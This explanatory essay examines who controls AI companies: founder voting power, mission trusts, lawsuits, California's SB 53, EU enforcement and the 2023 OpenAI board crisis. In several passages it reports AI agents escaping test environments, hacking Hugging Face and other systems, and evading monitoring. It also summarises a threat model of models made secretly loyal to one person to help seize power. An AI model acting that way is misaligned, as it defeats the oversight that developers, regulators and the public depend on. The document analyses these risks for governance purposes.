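Google had reason to refuse, because it had paid for years of research that earned little from outside customers and might have lost access to the results if the plan for independence had gone ahead. There is also no public evidence that Page or Brin personally blocked the plan. But they held a majority of the votes, so they could have insisted on it, and other shareholders could not have outvoted them.

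In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That may be right, but the promise was company policy, and nobody outside Google could stop the company from dropping it.

### When the founder is wrong

The first objection is that no one can remove a founder who makes a serious mistake. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and SpaceX's board, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large US pension funds, accepted that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value", but it objected that the public would supply the money and have almost no means of holding anyone accountable for its use.

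Meta's spending on virtual reality shows why the dispute over founder control is hard to settle with examples. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, as investors complained about the cost. Zuckerberg then cut thousands of jobs, and by early 2024 the shares had passed their old peak. The spending continued, and in 2025 the division responsible accounted for 18% of Meta's costs, or about $21 billion. Supporters can argue that an impatient board might have replaced Zuckerberg and missed the recovery. Critics can answer that the advertising business produced the recovery and that shareholders are still paying for the project they objected to.

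*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared American companies that went public with unequal voting rights between 1980 and 2015 to similar companies that had one class of stock. On average, the companies with unequal voting rights started out with a higher market valuation relative to their assets. The advantage faded as they aged, and it had disappeared by about six to nine years after the listing.

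Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), using data from 1971 to 2015. Young companies with unequal voting rights traded at a premium and were at least as efficient as others. As they matured, they fell behind single-class companies in valuation, profit margins, innovation and output per worker. The extra price investors paid for shares with more votes rose as the companies aged, which suggests that control was becoming more valuable to the people who had it.

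One likely cause is that founders tend to sell stock over time while keeping their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. If Meta loses $10 billion on a failed project, Zuckerberg's share of the loss is about $1.3 billion. Musk's share of an equal loss at SpaceX would now be about $4.5 billion. SpaceX says his large holding gives him a reason to want the company to succeed, but it also warns that he may sell most of it once the agreed period ends. The Class B rules would let him keep control of the board if he did.

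Another explanation is that a founder's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who was the best person to run a company at 30 may not be at 60, especially if the business has changed.

Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, came closest to testing a remedy: an expiry date, known as a sunset, on insiders' special votes. In a 2018 speech, he looked at companies that had listed with unequal votes over the previous 15 years. Nearly half had given insiders special votes forever, and he compared these with the companies that had sunsets. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but seven or more years later, the companies with permanent special votes traded at a large discount to the others.

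None of these studies could assign voting structures at random. A founder who agrees to a sunset may already be more confident, or more willing to listen to investors, than one who refuses. The averages also hide some enormous successes. The index company MSCI found in 2018 that stocks with unequal votes had outperformed the wider market over the previous decade, helped by large technology companies. Early shareholders in Alphabet, which has been public for 22 years, and Meta, public for 14, have generally made large gains. The evidence suggests that permanent founder control is usually worse for investors as a company ages, but there are exceptions that nobody can reliably pick in advance.

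The studies also measure only value to shareholders. A founder could make investors rich while taking risks with other people's safety, or reduce investors' returns by being careful.

### One person's power over AI

The second objection would apply even to a brilliant founder whose company never lost money. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They point out that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone, because even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, leak plans or desert. If AI systems could do that work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

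The report describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace people who owe loyalty to the law with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly make a model loyal to himself, and that model might pass the loyalty on to models it helps create, including ones that governments and armies later use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

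Voting control isn't necessary for any of these. Owning shares doesn't give anyone access to a model, and a hired chief executive or a head of state could also abuse one. Voting control matters because it removes people who might intervene. Forethought's remedies include independent checks for secret loyalties, limits on what a company's leaders can ask its models to do, and giving more than one group access to the best systems. A board can insist on these measures if it has the power to dismiss the chief executive, but it can only request them if the chief executive appoints its members.

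OpenAI's founders argued about the danger of one person controlling AGI long before the company had a valuable product. In September 2017, when Musk wanted majority ownership and the chief executive's job, Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, and he had helped start OpenAI partly because he feared that Google and DeepMind would have it. The talks failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board the next year.

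Musk wrote in early 2024 that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, the carmaker he runs, enough for influence "but not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). By that standard, he has far too many votes at SpaceX.

SpaceX also owns an unusual combination of assets: an AI developer, a social network, rockets and a satellite internet service. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, and Musk has served as a senior adviser to the president. Together, these assets would be useful to someone who wanted political power. None of this is evidence that Musk plans to abuse his position, and the government's business gives officials some leverage over him.

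There has been one small and clumsy example of a model deferring to its owner. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that the model had no opinions of its own and searched for what the company or Musk might think, and it changed the model's instructions. This looks more like an accident than a secret loyalty. Users could see the searches, but a deliberate and well-hidden loyalty would be much harder to find.

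The best argument for founder control relies on competition. If several founders each run a capable AI company, they can expose and resist one another, and a founder whom nobody can dismiss may be better able to refuse a government that wants to misuse AI. This argument holds only while the companies' AI capabilities stay close. Forethought worries especially about a developer that uses AI to speed up its own research and gets far ahead.

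### Legal duties and expiry dates

Founders can answer both objections by pointing out that the law still constrains them. Directors and controlling shareholders owe duties to the company, and investors have sometimes enforced them. In 2016 Zuckerberg proposed a class of non-voting stock that would have let him give away most of his shares and keep control of Meta, then called Facebook. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before the trial.

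The right to sue directors protects shareholders much less at SpaceX. Richard Tornetta owned only nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's pay in a Delaware court. A judge canceled the pay package in January 2024, although Delaware's Supreme Court later restored it. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Shareholders who want to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf must now own a combined 3% of its stock, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

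Besides Musk, the only holder above 3% in the prospectus's ownership table is a group of funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. The table covers only insiders and the largest holders, so a fund with 3% or 4% could be missing from it. Gracias's firm also leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20 billion in total. Other shareholders might want a court to examine deals of this kind.

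SpaceX's charter keeps directors liable for disloyalty to the company, but it lets Musk run competing businesses and take many opportunities elsewhere. Under Texas law, anyone who sues must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. The bylaws bar jury trials, and they bar class actions unless the company agrees. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), argued that Musk was destroying the three strongest levers shareholders have over a chief executive, starting with the vote.

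To put a proposal on the ballot, a shareholder must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes, which is impossible without soliciting Musk.

In addition, these duties are owed to the company and its shareholders. They might stop a founder from looting the business, but they give members of the public no claim against a founder who gains too much political power.

A sunset deals more directly with the problem of age. The Council of Institutional Investors urged SpaceX, if it insisted on unequal votes, to commit to a time limit on them. It generally recommends that such companies end unequal votes within seven years of listing, unless each class of shareholders votes for an extension. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* describe shareholder proposals that also suggest seven years, which is close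 to the age at which Cremers and his co-authors saw the premium disappear. A founder with a good record could persuade shareholders to vote for an extension.

None of the three companies has agreed to a sunset date for its supervoting shares. With some exceptions, these shares convert to ordinary shares when holders sell them, and founders often reply that this is enough of a limit because they will lose control as they sell. That argument fails at SpaceX, where a tiny holding can control the board. Anthropic's Class F stock has a different kind of sunset, which depends on how many founders or their successors remain. Meta's board responds that it reviews the share structure regularly and that its independent directors look after other shareholders' interests.

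A founder can also object that seven years is too short for the projects that justified the special votes. Developing rockets to Mars won't fit an investor's schedule, and a fixed date might encourage short-term shareholders to wait for it. But seven years may be too long to address the concern about political power. A sunset that started with SpaceX's listing in June 2026 would leave Musk in control until mid-2033, and the most dangerous period could come well before then.

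## The case for accountability to outside authorities

A time limit on a founder's votes would give more power to other shareholders but not to the public. Mission guardians, investors and founders all get their authority from a company's charter and contracts. People who prefer outside authorities see this as a weakness, because insiders tend to appoint one another. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they oversee. Insiders also control most of what the public learns, and key contracts behind the Trust and the SSC were still private in autumn 2026.

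Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people lose control of AI mainly by delegating it step by step, in organizations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish a report has no control. An off switch provides control only if someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

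The paper asks every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who takes responsibility for approving it? Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens once AI systems help build new ones faster than people can check them?

OpenAI could answer part of the first question by pointing to the SSC, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, not a committee. They also want the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and either evidence that the company has used or tested its power to stop or an honest statement that it has done neither. Anthropic would have more trouble, since Frazier found no explicit rule in its prospectus on who has the final say over a risky release.

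### Named decisions and published clocks

Their first proposal is that the company record every consequential decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The company would later add the outcome. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name. An independent supervisor would keep the evidence and the names of those who objected, so that junior employees could object without being punished for it.

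The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which safety tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. This would help at OpenAI, where managers may decide what counts as a safety question before the SSC hears about it. It could also expose quiet compromises, because outsiders would at least learn that someone had objected.

Naming people has risks. A company could blame one employee for a failure that many people caused, and managers who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such managers to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. A reasonable decision that ended badly would be defensible, but ignoring a warning without giving a written reason would not. Three of the four co-authors disclose that they work on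 tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in this kind of record.

They also want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. A separate independent body would decide in advance what counts as a complete review. In a hypothetical example, if a company builds a model every three months but one team needs four months to check each, the team falls another month behind with every model and is six months behind after six models. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a company carries into its next model. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs of the agents' unauthorized activity in May 2026 and the audit that revealed its significance.

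The comparison is only a warning sign, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Each company would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask companies only to publish all of this, which a company could do without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. But they expect many of the answers to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". Until the independent body exists, a company could start the building clock late or define the review narrowly. Publication would make a company more open, but someone outside it would still need the power to impose consequences.

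### Who can sue over a public benefit

The law gives the public little power to hold a public benefit corporation (PBC) accountable. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), a PBC's directors must consider the people its conduct affects, but they owe those people no duty that those people could sue to enforce.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the three interests. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. OpenAI was worth about $840 billion after its February 2026 investment round, so 2% would have cost nearly $17 billion. Anthropic's listing reduced its requirement to about 24,000 shares at the offer price. That makes its directors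 much easier to sue, but someone harmed by its models would still need $2 million of its stock.

Winning such a lawsuit is harder. Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors in a change of control on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends to international students and was running out of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue that let two existing lenders increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The lenders could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

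The court dismissed the shareholders' claims. They had conceded that the directors were independent and had criticized only the price. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), they also needed to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares the statute's protection to the business judgment rule, under which courts seldom second-guess directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.

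A shareholder who thought Anthropic had released a dangerous model would face the same difficulty. If the directors had read the safety tests and discussed the risks, they would probably win the lawsuit even if they had judged those risks badly. Owning Anthropic stock would not by itself be a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict don't act disloyally or in bad faith merely by striking the wrong balance, so they would seldom have to pay damages.

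The ruling does make it easier for a PBC to resist a bidder who wants to drop its safety commitments. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price, a duty known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that this duty doesn't apply to PBC directors, who can consider how a buyer would affect the public. That removes one of the legal pressures behind amoral drift. The court left open whether judges reviewing a sale of control should still ask if the directors balanced the competing interests reasonably.

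Shareholders may benefit more from the information such a dispute produces than from damages. Cooley noted that the court twice mentioned the plaintiffs' failure to demand company records before suing. The firm expects board minutes to be the main evidence in future cases. If shareholders obtained minutes showing that Anthropic's board had never discussed a known danger, they would have a much stronger case.

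### *Musk v. Altman*

As a donor, Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its mission. In August 2024, he sued Altman, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others in federal court. He alleged that they had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business worth $800 billion. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

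The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. For three weeks, jurors heard about OpenAI's founding, Altman's dismissal in 2023 and a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company without Musk. They decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said on May 18 that she would accept its verdict.

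The time limit for the charitable trust claim was three years, so the claim could not have arisen before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge had twice refused to decide the matter without a jury because the sides disagreed about the facts.

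The verdict concerned when Musk should have sued, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, still called the verdict "substantive". Musk's lawyer planned to appeal. A lot of money was at stake, since an expert for Musk had just begun to explain how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

Time limits on lawsuits protect defendants from old claims, but they work poorly when a company abandons its mission in small steps. A plaintiff may have little evidence of harm after the first step, but may miss the deadline by waiting for a clear pattern.

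Musk was also a poor representative of the public. He owned a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he wanted to sabotage a company he couldn't beat. That doesn't make his claim wrong, but few donors with purer motives could pay for such a lawsuit. Musk had also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the case. Bonta asked to be dismissed, arguing that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had no valid claim against him (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). Bonta's office held separate talks with OpenAI, which led to the conditions on its restructuring.

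### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue a company without owning shares in it or donating to it. Their power over charities gave California and Delaware leverage over OpenAI that they lack over SpaceX or Meta, which no charity controls. But they also enforce general laws against deception and public dangers, which apply to any company.

California Attorney General Bonta used such laws on November 16, 2026, when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's wider testing practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He calls this an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, a legal term for interference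 with rights that a whole community shares.

He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and put growth ahead of safety. If so, neither the SSC nor the directors' duty to consider only the mission prevented it. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

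According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The investigators therefore learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, which strongly supports the case for outside authorities. Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

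The standard penalty is small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two could owe $400,000 together, though the sum could be much larger if it counted every misled customer. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could come closer to outside control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, than anything a donor or small shareholder can obtain. But Bonta first has to persuade a court, and he sued four months after the attack.

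At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued both the company and Altman personally, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Being sued personally gives at least one executive a direct reason to care about the result.

### California's SB 53

California also has a law written for frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that puts it into practice. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also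 bars materially false statements about these risks and protects employees responsible for safety if they report serious dangers.

The companies write the rules that the state enforces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too fast for fixed rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and then checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

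The law is weak on verification. An August 2025 draft analyzed by Stanford Law School (2025) required independent audits, but the final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also moved assessments of models that companies use internally out of public view. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

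Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share price doesn't count as damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

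California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold in SB 53, its first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law therefore missed the kind of warning regulators most need, a serious failure that happened to do limited harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

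The duty to follow a published framework has also led to a dispute. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had then released three models without publishing any tiers (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

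Three violations would cost at most $3 million, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law may also encourage vague promises, since a company that never promised risk tiers couldn't break the law by leaving them out. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

### European powers and securities filings

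The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Unlike most outside bodies, the Commission can keep a model off the market in its territory, though the company could still use it elsewhere.

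The Commission may soon test its authority. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The companies might have a good defense, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to an October article in The Next Web. If those lawyers are right, European regulators might not be able to police the experiments that produce a product, even though they could block the finished product itself.

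Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose its main risks, and US investors can sue if the registration statement is materially false or misleading. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own AI development. In an amended filing on November 10, nine days before its listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed.

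The filing is directly relevant to the third question in *Who Can Say No?*, about AI that builds AI too fast for people to check. Anyone could read it, but only investors gained a practical choice, because they could decide not to buy. Nobody outside Anthropic gained the power to slow its research. Securities law protects people from losing money on a misleading offer, so a company that accurately describes a public danger has largely done what this part of the law requires.

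### Evaluators with employee access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work.

Such access could solve part of the information problem, because evaluators inside a company might notice a failed test or a worried engineer long before anyone could learn of either through a subpoena. Amodei offered bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that his plan leaves out most of what makes bank supervision work. The table is based on their comparison.

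| | Evaluators promised in September 2026 | Supervisor proposed in *Who Can Say No?* | Bank supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The same as an employee's | The same as an employee's | Works inside the bank |
| Funding | No independent source announced | A shared fund that all participating developers pay into | The state or a levy |
| If the company ignores a concern | Can warn or publish | Goes to a named manager, the board and then an independent body, with time limits | Moves from questions to warnings and orders |
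| Power to stop | None announced | Very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents working outside a closed test environment | Can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a license |

A company that pays its own supervisor can stop paying if the supervisor criticizes it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. If developers paid supervisors through a shared fund, it would be harder for one developer to punish its own supervisor, though developers as a group might still prefer lenient supervisors.

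Evaluators who can only warn may still have some influence. A public warning could lead customers to leave, investors to sell or an attorney general to open an investigation. But these responses depend on the evaluators' freedom to publish, and they take time, so they don't help much if a company plans to release a dangerous model the next morning.

Fried and Reiter's complaint about "agents without principals" would apply to a supervisor who could stop a release and whom neither the company nor its investors could dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, a fast right of appeal and published reasons for every override, but they admit that "there is no last checker". The independent body that would oversee the supervisor doesn't exist yet.

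Supervisors can also have power and fail to use it. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but they never used their strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Supervising AI would be harder still because many people with the right expertise have worked for a developer or may want to. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and another OpenAI.

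Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract between developers and the supervisor, as New York banks did when they let their clearing house examine and expel members before the United States had a central bank. But a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so they think lasting supervision needs a law. They also suggest that the supervisor's power to order a stop should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign isn't the only one to fall behind.

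### Borders and the abuse of state power

Even a law binds a developer only where a government can enforce it. If California or the European Union made developers wait, a competitor in China could continue. Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that stronger global agreements are unlikely. State laws are also vulnerable within the United States, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

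This objection is weaker when the danger comes from one company's own carelessness. A regulator who makes OpenAI secure its test environment prevents attacks from that environment, whatever Chinese developers do. Foreign companies must follow European rules if they want to sell in Europe. Rival countries have also sometimes agreed to inspections, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But AI training may be harder to inspect than missiles, because a developer could hide what it is training in an ordinary-looking data center.

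Governments could also abuse their power over AI companies. They buy AI for their armies and intelligence agencies, so they may want a company to take risks that an independent regulator would forbid. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract, so its protection is weakest when the customer is the federal government, the most powerful customer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models shows that a company's refusal can also check government power.

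A less dramatic danger is selective enforcement. California and Florida elect their attorneys general, who may gain politically from suing a famous company. A prosecutor who can choose among several developers with similar failures has a lot of discretion, even if OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out is self-serving. Officials could threaten lawsuits to win favors unrelated to safety.

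Rosenbacke and colleagues look to investors and customers, as well as governments, to hold developers accountable. Investors could independently refuse to fund a developer that can't answer the three questions, and hospitals, banks and other customers could refuse to buy from it. Governments would also keep decision records for their own advanced AI. The contents could be secret if necessary, but the existence of each record would be public. Spreading power makes it harder for one official to control every check, but it may also leave a company facing several outsiders who can ask questions, withhold money or impose fines, and none who can stop a dangerous model in time.

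## Do mission controls hold under pressure?

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust can change who runs an AI company, a power most outside authorities lack. Only a handful of known events have tested either body. The most famous is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The useful questions about each test are who held the formal power, whether they used it, who resisted and with what leverage, and what followed.

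### November 2023, day by day

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the business at the time. Three directors had left earlier in the year, and six remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without notice or a formal meeting, so four votes were enough. Before the three departures, it would have taken five. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote.

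On Thursday, November 16, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman asking him to join a video call the next day. The board had meanwhile asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to take over as chief executive, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). On Friday, four directors dismissed Altman, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public.

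On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices, but gave no other explanation. Microsoft said it remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI under Murati, but it joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return, Fortune (2023) reported. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the company had a backup plan within 24 hours of the dismissal. The American Bazaar described it as a plan to absorb OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff.

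Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped lead the dismissal and now publicly regretted it. Some investors were considering legal action. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still refused to give way and were prepared to see whether the staff would leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That evening, Nadella said OpenAI's governance would have to change, according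 to Jones's *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (2023). During the crisis, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who confirmed this in his 2026 testimony, was "not excited" about the idea, according to CTech.

On the night of November 21, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board, with Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation. On November 29, OpenAI formally reinstated both men and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

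The directors therefore had the power to dismiss Altman and used it, and nobody could outvote them. The staff had no vote, but they could leave. If they had left, the directors would have kept control of a company that could no longer do much, and the people who built its models would have moved to Microsoft, which has no mission guardian. Holding out could have damaged the mission the directors were trying to protect. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides. He testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

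Nobody can know how many employees would have left. Moving hundreds of people to Microsoft would have taken time, and their OpenAI stock might have become worthless. But Microsoft's offer made the threat much more believable, because nobody who signed the letter had to worry about finding a job. Nadella testified that he had feared a mass departure to a new company, Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His offer protected Microsoft's investment whether employees left or stayed, and it weakened the board's position.

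### A breakdown of trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

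The review also criticized how the directors had acted. They moved quickly and did not warn important partners, carry out a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

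OpenAI never published a full report, and the review did not produce a written one, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Tech Brew summarized in 2026. The directors who received the findings had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a conclusion that supported it. OpenAI's summary is more credible because it includes findings that favor the old board, but outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

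Testimony at the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit provided much of the detail missing from the summary. Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also begun to doubt that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business, just as she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

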